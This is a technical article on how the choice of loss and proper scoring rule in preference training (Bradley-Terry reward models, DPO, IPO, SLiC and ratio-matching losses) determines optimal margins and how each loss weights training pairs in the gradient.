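# How the choice of scoring rule affects what a preference-trained model learns

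## Preference data, the losses fitted to it, and proper scoring rules

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons between responses. A person or another model reads a prompt with two candidate responses and marks the better one. An algorithm then searches for a model whose scores agree with those marks, using a loss function to measure how badly they disagree. Developers usually choose the logistic loss, which belongs to a large family called proper scoring rules. Meteorologists and statisticians have studied these rules since 1950 as a way of grading probability forecasts. Many of them lead to the same model in theory, but actual training never quite meets the theory's conditions, so the choice of loss affects what the model learns.

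### Pairs, rewards and margins

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response the annotator preferred. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how teams collect these pairs. Annotators commonly compare the responses on a scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. The training set then usually records only which response was preferred, not how strongly. The "chosen" response was only judged better than one alternative, so both responses may be wrong, or both right. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, a team can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without using an annotator.

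Each label depends on an underlying probability p, the fraction of a great many annotators who would prefer the first response if shown the same pair. This fraction is near 1 when the first response is good and the second is an obvious blunder, and near 0.5 when the two are paraphrases of the same answer. We don't observe p, because the standard dataset records only one draw per pair, with one response marked as the winner and the other as the loser.

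A reward model is a network, usually a language model with an extra output layer, that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Subtract the second response's number from the first's and the result is the margin, z. Most teams turn the margin into a probability with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, and which has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. It puts the probability that the first response wins at

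q = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid σ converts a margin into a probability q. A margin of 0 gives q = 0.5, a margin of 0.85 gives 0.7, and a margin of 2.2 gives 0.9. σ is loosely called the model's link, though statisticians call it the inverse link and reserve "link" for the function that converts a probability back to a margin.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts preferences from differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey that describes Bradley-Terry as the dominant formulation for reward models, warns that a single reward has no probabilistic meaning. Using differences also restricts which preferences the model can represent. If response A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the two reward margins add up, and the model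 must predict that A beats C with probability of about 0.84, even though annotators may prefer A at a different rate.

Developers fit the reward model by choosing the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. This means minimising the average logistic loss, −log σ(z), where the margin z is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. The loss is 0.13 when z is 2 and 2.13 when z is −2.

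### How DPO arrives at the same margin

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two phases. The first fits a reward model, and the second trains the policy, the language model that writes the responses, to earn high reward without drifting far from a frozen reference model. The second phase maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that developers can combine the two phases into one.

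First, solve the second phase on paper. For a given reward r, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y a response, and Z(x) the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on the subject, goes through the algebra line by line. Apart from a sign, the factor β and a term that does not depend on the policy, the objective is the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side above. A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is the right-hand side.

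Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

This would be useless on its own, because Z(x) runs over every possible response and nobody can compute it. But Bradley-Terry needs only a difference of rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt. So in the third step the Z terms cancel:

z = β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)].

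Put this z into the logistic loss and gradient descent can adjust the policy directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The coefficient β sets how much movement a given preference demands. To reach q = 0.7 with β = 1, the policy must raise the odds of the first response against the second by a factor of 2.3 over the reference. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 4,800. (That is less violent than it sounds. Spread over 200 tokens, it comes to roughly 4% a token.)

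Both methods, then, compute a margin for each pair, pass it through the sigmoid and apply a loss to the resulting probability. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat DPO as exactly this, binary logistic prediction whose input is a prompt with two responses. The logarithm in the loss enters only at the very end, and nothing in the three steps requires it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, trace the two ingredients to different theories: the Bradley-Terry model comes from the theory of human choice, while the log loss comes from Leonard Savage's theory of proper losses, which allows many others. A developer could keep the sigmoid and train on (1 − q)² instead of −log q. (Some well-known alternatives, such as the hinge loss and squared losses on the margin, work on z directly.)

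### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a loss to a predicted probability once the outcome is known. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster announces q. Write ℓ(1,q) for the loss if the event happens and ℓ(0,q) for the loss if it does not. The expected loss is

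p · ℓ(1,q) + (1 − p) · ℓ(0,q).

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a scoring rule proper if announcing q = p always achieves the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other announcement does as well. For example, suppose a rule assigns a loss of 1 when the forecast favours the wrong side, 0 when it favours the right side, and 0.5 when it is exactly 0.5. This rule is proper because announcing p never does worse than any other announcement. It is not strictly proper, because when p = 0.7, announcing 0.51 or 0.99 does just as well. A forecaster scored by this rule therefore has no reason to report more than which side is more likely.

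*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) gives three classical strictly proper rules: the log, Brier and spherical scores. It writes them as rewards, so the table reverses their signs to make them losses, and shifts or rescales them where that simplifies the formula. The table also includes absolute error because it looks just as reasonable but is not proper.

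| Rule | Loss if the first response wins | Loss if the second wins |
|---|---|---|
| Log | −log q | −log(1 − q) |
| Brier | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Spherical | 1 − q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | 1 − (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) |
| Absolute error | 1 − q | q |

The log rule with q = σ(z) is the logistic loss, which equals −log σ(z) for a pair whose first response won. The loss for a confident mistake can be arbitrarily large under the log rule but is at most 1 under the other three.

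Any strictly concave curve H over the interval from 0 to 1 gives a strictly proper scoring rule. The loss for a forecast q comes from the tangent to the curve at q. The tangent's height at 1 is the loss if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the loss if it does not. If the event's true probability is p, the expected loss is the tangent's height at p. The curve lies below each of its tangents except where they touch, so the lowest tangent at p is the one drawn at p, and only the honest forecast q = p minimizes the expected loss. The parabola q(1 − q) gives the Brier rule, and the entropy curve gives the log rule. Gneiting and Raftery prove, in a rigorous version of a theorem of Savage's, that apart from some degenerate cases every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event arises this way.

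The rules differ in how much they penalize a wrong forecast. In the picture, this penalty is the gap between the tangent and the curve, which depends on how sharply the curve bends. Dawid and Musio give the gap as (p − q)² for the Brier rule and as a KL divergence for the log rule.

For a pair with p = 0.7, predicting 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 under the Brier rule.

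| Expected loss when p = 0.7 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.693 | **0.611** | 0.765 |
| Brier | 0.250 | **0.210** | 0.250 |
| Spherical | 0.293 | **0.238** | 0.271 |
| Absolute error | 0.500 | 0.420 | **0.340** |

Expected loss under the log, Brier and spherical rules is lowest when the predicted probability q equals the true probability p, but this isn't true of absolute error. When p = 0.7, the expected absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling until q = 1. The same happens for any p above one half, which students are asked to show in a set of teaching notes, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026). A reward model that minimised absolute error perfectly would identify the preferred response in every pair, but would predict it with certainty whether the split was 51–49 or 99–1.

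The three strictly proper rules rank the two incorrect forecasts in the outer columns, 0.5 and 0.9, differently. The 0.5 forecast scores better under the log rule, 0.9 scores better under the spherical rule, and the two tie under the Brier rule. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules generally rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with infinite data.

### Why the same minimum can give different models

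In theory, training with either of two scoring rules should give the same model if both rules have their minimum at the same prediction. Wills and colleagues state the standard result that, over all possible functions of a prompt and two responses, the logistic loss is minimised by the log-odds of each pair, log(p/(1 − p)). The Brier and spherical rules have the same minimiser when used with the same sigmoid, since σ(z) = p has only one solution. These log-odds are the optimum with infinite data. Dawid and Musio add that, under the usual regularity conditions, fitting a correct model by minimising a proper score gives estimates that converge on the truth as the sample grows.

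The result assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent the true probabilities, and an optimiser that reaches the minimum. Any difference therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail.

Data run short first, if only because of the price. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference labels at around $500,000. But scarcity alone does not make the rules give different results. Suppose ten annotators label one pair, seven of them favour the first response, and the model can set that pair's margin freely. The average loss over the ten labels is the expected loss with 0.7 in place of p, so a fitted probability of 0.7 minimises it under the log, Brier and spherical rules, whatever the true p may be. The rules give different results when pairs share parameters, as they always do in a language model. A change that improves the fit on one pair then worsens it on another,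 and the rules weigh the two errors differently. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this as a difference in inductive bias, since the true model minimises the population loss under every proper rule, but the rules favour different models in finite samples.

Even with unlimited data, a model with limited capacity can learn different probabilities under different scoring rules. If a crude model can output only 0.5 or 0.9 for the pair in the table, it settles on 0.5 under the log rule and 0.9 under the spherical rule, while the two outputs score equally well under the Brier rule. Real networks are far more flexible, but *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out that minimising over all predictors is infeasible, and that practitioners always search a restricted family that is unlikely to contain the truth. Preferences add an obstacle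 that scale cannot remove. If annotators favour A over B and B over C with probability 0.7 each, but A over C with probability 0.6, no assignment of rewards reproduces all three numbers. Because more capacity would not help, Wills and colleagues distinguish this failure of the preference model from a shortage of capacity.

The last of the three is optimisation. Błasiok and colleagues observe that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, finds only approximate local minima. Two losses with the same minimum still have different slopes elsewhere, so models trained on them for the same number of steps will generally learn different margins. Developers also won't always want to minimise the loss fully. When each pair carries a single label, a large enough network can often fit every label. Under any of the three strictly proper rules, the training loss then keeps falling as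 the margins grow towards infinity, so the margins the model learns depend on when training stops.

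## Which preference losses have the same infinite-data optimum

Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training brings each pair's margin to its infinite-data optimum, a value that depends on the loss and on the true preference probability p. The logistic loss and the Brier rule have the same optimum, the log-odds of p. Some other losses have a different optimum, but a developer could still calculate p from it. For the remaining losses, the optimum shows only which response most annotators prefer.

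### How to find the optimum

Write L(z) for the loss on a pair whose preferred response leads the other by a margin z. If the first response wins with probability p and leads by z, the expected loss is

p · L(z) + (1 − p) · L(−z),

because the margin changes sign when the label goes to the second response. At the minimum of a smooth loss the two slopes balance, so p · L′(z) = (1 − p) · L′(−z). Rearranging gives

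p = L′(−z) / [L′(z) + L′(−z)].

The right-hand side depends only on the margin z. If it strictly increases with z, it is a link function determined by the loss, and it maps the optimal margin to the true probability. This function is σ(z) for the logistic loss, σ(2z) for the exponential loss and (1 + z)/2 for the squared loss.

The table gives the optimum for a pair with p = 0.8. For a policy trained as in DPO, the last two columns show the factor e^(z/β) by which training multiplies the reference model's odds of the first response against the second.

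| Loss | L(z) | Optimal margin for p > ½ | At p = 0.8 | Odds factor, β = 1 | Odds factor, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1.386 | 4 | 1,048,576 |
| Brier on σ(z) ("Savage loss") | σ(−z)² | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1.386 | 4 | 1,048,576 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.693 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 2p − 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 403 |
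| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, (1 − z)/2)) | anything from 1 up | 1 or more | 2.7 or more | 22,026 or more |
| Sigmoid | σ(−z) | none | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | none | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, matched three of these losses to existing methods: the logistic loss to DPO, the hinge loss to SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) and the squared loss to IPO (identity preference optimization). They found no counterpart for the exponential and Savage losses. They also proved that minimising one of these losses directly gives the same policy as fitting a reward model with that loss and then using KL-regularised reinforcement learning, so the table applies to both ways of training.

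With β = 1 and a reference model that gives the two responses equal probability, DPO's optimal policy produces the first response four times as often as the second, which matches the annotators' 80–20 split. The squared loss (IPO) leads to about 65–35 and the hinge loss to 73–27. Under the sigmoid and unhinged losses, the second response's share goes to zero. With β = 0.1, a more usual setting, all of these policies produce the first response nearly always, but its odds are 2,600 times as high under DPO as under IPO.

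### The same scoring rule with two links

The Brier rule appears in the table twice, with different links between the margin z and the probability q. Its loss for a pair whose first response won is (1 − q)². Setting q = σ(z) gives the Savage loss, σ(−z)². Setting q = (1 + z)/2 gives (1 − z)²/4, which is IPO's squared loss apart from a constant factor. Statisticians call such a combination of scoring rule and link a composite loss. The best forecast is q = 0.8 in both cases, but the corresponding margin is 1.386 with the first link and 0.6 with the second. A strictly proper scoring rule therefore determines the optimal probability, but the optimal margin also depends on the link.

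The optimal margin for the exponential loss is half the log-odds for every p, so a developer can compensate for the different link by halving β. For example, the exponential loss with β = 0.05 has the same optimal policy as DPO with β = 0.1.

No single change of β does this for the squared loss, because the log-odds are about twice 2p − 1 near p = 0.5 but 4.7 times as large at p = 0.99. A reward model also cannot set each margin separately. Suppose annotators follow the earlier Bradley-Terry example, in which the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.84 and the logistic margins add up. The squared loss has optimal margins of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.69, which do not add up, so no reward model can match all three. If the three pairs are equally common, the best compromise has margins of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.73, which the link (1 + z)/2 turns into probabilities of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.86. These are close to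 the true probabilities, but more data would not bring them closer.

Tang and colleagues point out that, under the squared loss, the optimal reward for a response is, up to a constant and a scale factor, the average probability that the response beats another one drawn from the data. This is true whether or not preferences follow Bradley-Terry. If they do, this reward ranks responses correctly, because a response with a higher true reward is more likely to beat any given alternative.

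Small changes to a loss can alter its link too. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, subtracts a fixed target γ from the margin before applying the logistic loss. Because the subtraction applies whichever response won, it moves nonzero optimal margins further from zero instead of raising every optimum by γ. With γ = 1, the optimum at p = 0.8 is 2.15, compared with 2.39 if it had risen by γ, and the optimum at p = 0.5 stays at zero. A developer who reads σ(z − γ) as a preference probability therefore gets the wrong number.

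### Losses that recover only the preferred side

Under the hinge loss, the optimal margin is 1 whether a pair splits annotators 51–49 or 99–1, whereas the logistic optima are 0.04 and 4.6. The expected hinge loss is linear in the margin between −1 and 1, so its minimum is at 1 when p is above 1/2 and at −1 when p is below 1/2, however far p is from 1/2.

The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses are symmetric, meaning that L(z) and L(−z) add up to a constant. For such a loss the slopes at z and −z are equal, so the formula for p gives one half at every margin where the slope isn't zero. No smooth interior minimum can exist unless p is exactly one half. The sigmoid loss is the absolute error described earlier, with the sigmoid as its link. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give up recovering p in exchange for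 robustness to mislabelled pairs. In practice something other than the loss has to stop the margins growing, and in an experiment with images of digits they clipped every reward to between −20 and 20.

The hinge loss and the common symmetric losses are still classification-calibrated, as are the logistic, exponential and squared losses, meaning that the margin at the optimum has the same sign as the majority preference. Tang and colleagues require a closely related property, that the loss be decreasing at z = 0. This rules out some plausible losses, such as max(0, −z), which is zero whenever the preferred response scores higher. If annotators disagree at all, the optimum of this loss is a margin of zero, which doesn't show which response the majority prefers.

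Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward that gets only the sides right is enough for some improvement. They call a reward rank-preserving if it puts responses in the same order as the true reward, and show that KL-regularised training on any such reward produces a policy with a higher expected true reward than the reference model. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the learned reward, so if the order is right, better responses have larger factors. The gain in expected true reward equals the covariance, under the reference model, between the true reward and this factor. This covariance is positive because the two rise together. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability and that at least two responses differ in quality.

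This guarantee is weak because it doesn't specify the size of the improvement. A policy that always writes the 51% response instead of the 49% one satisfies it.

Nishimori and colleagues then argue that minimising any classification-calibrated loss gives a rank-preserving reward. They assume that the majority always favours the response with the higher true reward and that every pair can appear in the data. But their argument treats each pair separately, so it works only if a single set of rewards has differences that are optimal for every pair. Suppose A beats B and C with probability 0.51 each, B beats C with probability 0.99, and the three pairs are equally common. The true order is A, B, C. But B wins 74% of its comparisons and A only 51%, so both the squared loss and the logistic loss give B the highest reward. The theorem holds when one set of rewards can fit every pair, for instance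 when the logistic loss is used on preferences that follow Bradley-Terry.

### A family of losses with DPO's optimum

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, constructed a large family of losses that all have the same optimum as DPO. They work with odds instead of probabilities. For a pair whose first response won, the data ratio is the odds against that result,

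R_data = (1 − p)/p,

and the model's version of the same quantity is

R = e^(−z) = [π(y₂|x) π_ref(y₁|x) / (π(y₁|x) π_ref(y₂|x))]^β.

When p = 0.8, R_data is 0.25, and the model matches it when z = 1.386.

To measure how far R is from R_data, choose any strictly convex function h and take the Bregman divergence

h(R_data) − h(R) − h′(R)(R_data − R).

This is the gap at R_data between the curve h and its tangent at R. The tangent construction is the same as for proper scoring rules, but with the curve flipped vertically and odds on the horizontal axis, so the gap is positive unless R = R_data.

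As it stands nobody can compute this, since R_data contains the unknown p. The first term, h(R_data), doesn't matter, because it is the same for every model. The terms h′(R)R − h(R) depend only on the model. That leaves −h′(R) · R_data. In the average over the data, a win for the first response has weight p, and

p · h′(R) · (1 − p)/p = (1 − p) · h′(R).

But 1 − p is the weight of the opposite result, a win for the second response. The awkward term is therefore an ordinary average over the pairs that came out the other way. Swapping winner and loser turns R into 1/R, so the loss for each recorded pair is

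h′(R)R − h(R) − h′(1/R),

which needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two responses. Averaged over the data, it equals the average divergence plus a constant.

The common optimum follows at once. The average divergence is zero only if R = R_data for every pair, which means e^(−z) = (1 − p)/p, or z = log(p/(1 − p)). In terms of the policy,

π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

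The ratios of every two responses' probabilities determine the whole distribution, because the probabilities add up to one. The argument holds for any strictly convex h, provided that the preferences follow Bradley-Terry with no probability equal to 0 or 1, the data cover every pair, and the policy can match all the ratios.

Different choices of h give losses that look unrelated. Two of the losses below, KLIEP (the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure) and LSIF (least-squares importance fitting), come from older methods for estimating probability ratios. Kim and colleagues proposed the scaled Basu's power (SBA) family, which has an adjustable exponent λ. The table omits additive constants.

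| Name | h(R) | Loss in terms of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | [R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)]/2 | log(1 + e^(−z)) |
| Brier on σ(z) | 1/(2(1 + R)) | σ(−z)² |
| KLIEP | R log R − R | e^(−z) − z |
| LSIF | (R − 1)² | e^(−2z) − 2e^z |
| SBA with λ = −½ | R − √R | e^(−z/2) |

The last row is the exponential loss on half the margin, so its optimum is the full log-odds. Switching from the exponential loss to this one changes only β. The KLIEP and LSIF losses have no lower limit as z grows, but they still have a finite optimum whenever annotators disagree, because the penalty on the minority's labels grows faster. All five are strictly proper scoring rules once e^(−z) is replaced by (1 − q)/q. They differ in how strongly each pair influences the model during training.

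### Changing the regulariser changes the target

A developer can also generalise DPO at an earlier step, by replacing the KL divergence that keeps the policy near the reference model. Kim and colleagues contrast their family with f-DPO, which replaces it with other divergences from the same class, called f-divergences. The reward of a response becomes β · f′(π/π_ref), where f is the function that defines the divergence. The logistic loss and sigmoid are unchanged, so the optimal reward margin is still the log-odds, but it corresponds to a different policy.

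Suppose the only possible responses are the two in the pair, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and p = 0.8. With β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy produces the second response about once in a million times. With the same β but the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of policy and reference, f′(u) = −1/u and the optimal policy produces the second response 3.5% of the time. Both policies predict the annotators' preferences perfectly. They differ because the forward divergence becomes infinite when the policy gives zero probability to a response that the reference model could produce.

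The original form of f-PO, a related method, matches the policy to DPO's target, but it needs a learned reward model and sums over many responses. The simplified form for preference pairs applies a function to q directly, and Kim and colleagues show that this doesn't preserve the optimum in general. For example, one version has the loss −(1 − q) log q, and at p = 0.8 its expected value is lowest at q = 0.69 rather than 0.8.

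### Any decreasing loss, any choice model

If the link matters this much, which losses can go with which links? Zhou and colleagues have a surprisingly permissive answer. Take any strictly increasing function ψ of the margin, to serve as the loss when the second response wins, and any strictly increasing function F that turns margins into probabilities. They prove that there is always a strictly proper scoring rule with

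ψ(z) = ℓ(0, F(z)).

The proof builds the rule. Half of it is already fixed, since ℓ(0,q) has to be ψ(F⁻¹(q)). The other half, the loss when the first response wins, must make honesty the best policy. When the derivatives exist, this requires

ℓ′(1,q) = −[(1 − q)/q] · ℓ′(0,q),

where the dash denotes the slope in q. Integrating gives ℓ(1,q). If the true probability is p, the slope of the expected loss is then ℓ′(0,q) · (q − p)/q, which is negative below p and positive above it. The lowest point is at q = p.

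Zhou and colleagues conclude that designers of preference losses need not tie themselves to Bradley-Terry or to any other particular model of choice. Their framework even covers annotators who sometimes decline to choose, so that the probabilities of the two responses add up to less than one. Nor does the loss have to be convex, a property that most variants of DPO share. (The Savage loss lacks it, since no convex function can fall from 1 to 0 over the whole range of margins.)

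The theorem has weaker implications for training than this may suggest, because the two halves of the constructed rule need not mirror each other, whereas preference training applies one function to every pair, whichever response won. For the sigmoid loss with the sigmoid link, the fixed half is ℓ(0,q) = q, and the construction supplies ℓ(1,q) = q − log q. Together they are strictly proper. But training on the sigmoid loss uses ℓ(1,q) = 1 − q instead, which makes the full rule absolute error, and the margins grow without limit.

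The same problem affects a non-convex loss that Zhou and colleagues designed as an illustration. It follows e^(−z) for most margins but levels off towards a ceiling a for badly wrong predictions. When the odds p/(1 − p) are below a²/4, it has the same optimum as the exponential loss, half the log-odds. Above that threshold it has no finite optimum, because the capped penalty on the minority's labels is too small to stop the margin from growing without limit. With a = 3, one of the values they tried, this happens for every pair with p above 0.69.

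The theorem doesn't cover non-monotone losses such as IPO's squared loss, (z − 1)², which rises again once the margin z passes 1. According to *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025), if a response already leads by a margin of 3, another label in its favour pulls the margin down towards 1. The paper's guarantee that a small amount of extra evidence for a response won't reduce its lead therefore doesn't apply to IPO. Zhou and colleagues' list of DPO variants includes the squared loss with the rising part removed, so that it stays at zero once the predicted probability reaches 1. Setting the loss to zero above z = 1 leaves the optimum at 2p − 1 for any pair on which annotators disagree.

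Monotonicity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss to recover p. The unclipped squared loss fails the theorem's monotonicity condition, but its optimum for a single pair determines p exactly. The optimum of the sigmoid loss, which satisfies the condition, determines only which side is preferred.

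## How each loss weights the training pairs

Losses with the same infinite-data optimum can give very different weights to the same training pair. Suppose a model gives the preferred response only a 1% chance of winning. Under the logistic loss, this pair has about twice as much weight in the gradient as a pair the model considers even. Under the Brier rule with the same sigmoid, it has about a thirteenth as much weight as the even pair. Any proper scoring rule can be written as a sum of losses on yes-or-no decisions, and the weights on training pairs follow from how much each decision counts in that sum.

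### Scoring rules as collections of decisions

Suppose a chatbot gives the second response by default, and an engineer must decide whether to switch to the first. A mistaken switch carries a penalty of t, and a missed switch carries a penalty of 1 − t. If users prefer the first response with probability p, the average penalty is (1 − p)t for switching and p(1 − t) for staying, so switching is better when p is above t. Each threshold t therefore corresponds to a ratio between the two penalties. At t = 0.9, the penalty for a mistaken switch is nine times the penalty for a missed one, and the engineer should switch only when p is above 0.9.

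If the engineer switches when a forecast q is above t, we can score the forecaster by the result of that decision. This scoring rule is proper, because no forecast leads to better decisions than the true probability. Dawid and Musio show that almost any decision problem gives a proper rule in this way. But a rule with a single threshold isn't strictly proper, and neither is the earlier rule that checked only which side the forecast favoured.

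To reward precision, add up the costs over many thresholds, counting the decision at threshold t with weight ω(t). If the first response wins, the forecaster pays 1 − t for each threshold above q, where the engineer failed to switch. If the second wins, the forecaster pays t for each threshold below q. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, write the totals as

ℓ(1,q) = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) ω(t) dt,

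ℓ(0,q) = ∫ from 0 to q of t ω(t) dt.

Setting ω(t) = 1 gives (1 − q)²/2 and q²/2, which is half the Brier rule. Setting ω(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) cancels the factor 1 − t in the first integral and leaves the integral of 1/t, which is −log q. The second integral becomes −log(1 − q), so this choice of ω gives the log rule.

Any non-negative ω gives a proper rule if the integrals are finite, and the rule is strictly proper if ω is also positive on every interval. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen trace the formula to 1966 in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (2005). They credit the most general version to Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), which also shows that essentially every proper rule has this form. In the earlier picture of a concave curve and its tangents, ω(t) measures how sharply the curve bends at t.

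The thresholds also explain why the log, Brier and spherical rules ranked two wrong forecasts differently. When p = 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 leads to the wrong decision at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and a forecast of 0.5 does so between 0.5 and 0.7. Each wrong decision adds |t − p|, weighted by ω(t), to the expected loss. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, so the two forecasts tie. The log rule's ω rises from 4 at t = 0.5 to 11 at t = 0.9, which makes the 0.9 forecast worse. The spherical rule's ω falls from 2.8 to 1.3 over the same range, which makes the 0.5 forecast worse.

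With real forecasts the effect can be large. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The rank correlation between their Brier and log scores was only 0.15. One forecaster came third under the Brier rule and last under the log rule, having made extreme forecasts that sometimes proved wrong. (Ten people is a small sample, and earlier studies had often found that the common rules gave similar rankings.)

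Forecasters of world events may have reason to weight high and low thresholds differently, for instance if missing a war is worse than raising a false alarm. But in preference data, the order of the two responses is usually arbitrary. Preference losses apply the same function to every pair, so their ω is the same at t and 1 − t.

### From thresholds to gradients

Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss, and differentiating the integrals removes them. The slope of ℓ(1,q) with respect to q is −(1 − q)ω(q), and the slope of ℓ(0,q) is qω(q). If y is 1 when the first response won and 0 otherwise, both equal −(y − q)ω(q). The slope of the sigmoid is q(1 − q), so the chain rule gives

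dℓ/dz = −(y − q) · w(q), where w(q) = q(1 − q) ω(q).

Here y − q is the error, and for a given prediction it is the same under every rule. The rules differ in the weight function w(q). For the log rule, the factors in w(q) cancel, leaving w(q) = 1. For the Brier rule in its usual form, (1 − q)², ω is 2, so w(q) = 2q(1 − q). For KLIEP, the member of Kim, Bae and colleagues' ratio-matching family with loss e^(−z) − z, the weight is 1/(q(1 − q)).

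The gradient in the model's parameters is the error times the gradient of the margin z. If annotators label the same pair many times, the average error is p − q, the true probability minus the predicted one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the expected DPO gradient as this difference times the gradient of the margin. Another proper rule multiplies this by a weight w(q), which cannot change where the gradient is zero. At p = q = 0.9, for example, nine labels in ten pull the margin up with an error of 0.1 and one pulls it down with an error of 0.9, so the pulls cancel whatever the weight.

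The gradients from the two possible outcomes balance only because w(q) is the same whichever response won. Buzas (2023), in *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression*, proves more generally that a smooth, non-increasing loss is consistent with the sigmoid link exactly when its gradient is the logistic gradient times a non-negative even function of the margin z, one with the same value at z and −z. The sigmoid loss σ(−z), which has no finite optimum, does not meet this condition because it weights the error by q when the first response wins and by 1 − q when the second wins.

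Buzas's result also lets a developer start by choosing how to weight the training pairs. If the developer multiplies the logistic gradient by any positive even function of the margin, the optimum stays at the log-odds. The developer doesn't need a formula for the loss, because gradient descent uses only the gradient.

The log rule has a constant w, even though it puts so much weight on extreme thresholds, because the sigmoid flattens as q approaches 0 or 1. Raising the margin by 0.1 raises q by 0.025 when q is 0.5, but by only 0.001 when q is 0.99, so the forecast crosses far fewer thresholds. The log rule's larger ω near 0 and 1 exactly offsets this. Buja and colleagues call a link canonical when it makes w constant, and show that every strictly proper rule has one, unique apart from shifting and rescaling the margin.

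The Brier rule's canonical link is the straight line q = (1 + z)/2, which gives IPO's squared loss. IPO therefore weights all errors equally, while the same rule with a sigmoid link gives little weight to extreme predictions.

### Which pairs pull hardest

The table gives each loss's pull on one pair, which is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin. The pair's preferred response has predicted probability q, and all five losses use the sigmoid link.

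| Loss | Weight w(q) | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | 1/(q(1 − q)) | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Exponential on z/2 | 1/(2√(q(1 − q))) | 4.97 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.050 |
| Log (DPO) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Spherical | q(1 − q)/(q² + (1 − q)²)^(3/2) | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.354 | 0.012 | 0.0001 |
| Brier | 2q(1 − q) | 0.020 | 0.162 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.0002 |

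Only the ratios within a row matter, because in plain gradient descent multiplying a loss by a constant is the same as changing the learning rate. Moving from q = 0.5 to q = 0.01 multiplies the pull by 50 under KLIEP, by 10 under the exponential loss and by 2 under the log rule, but reduces it by more than 90% under the Brier rule.

In an example batch of 100 pairs, the preferred response has q = 0.01 in 2 pairs, 0.1 in 8, 0.5 in 40, 0.9 in 40 and 0.99 in 10. If every margin is equally sensitive to the parameters, each group's share of the total pull is as follows.

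| Share of total pull | 2 pairs at 0.01 | 8 pairs at 0.1 | 40 pairs at 0.5 | 40 pairs at 0.9 | 10 pairs at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | 48% | 19% | 19% | 11% | 2% |
| Log | 6% | 22% | 60% | 12% | 0.3% |
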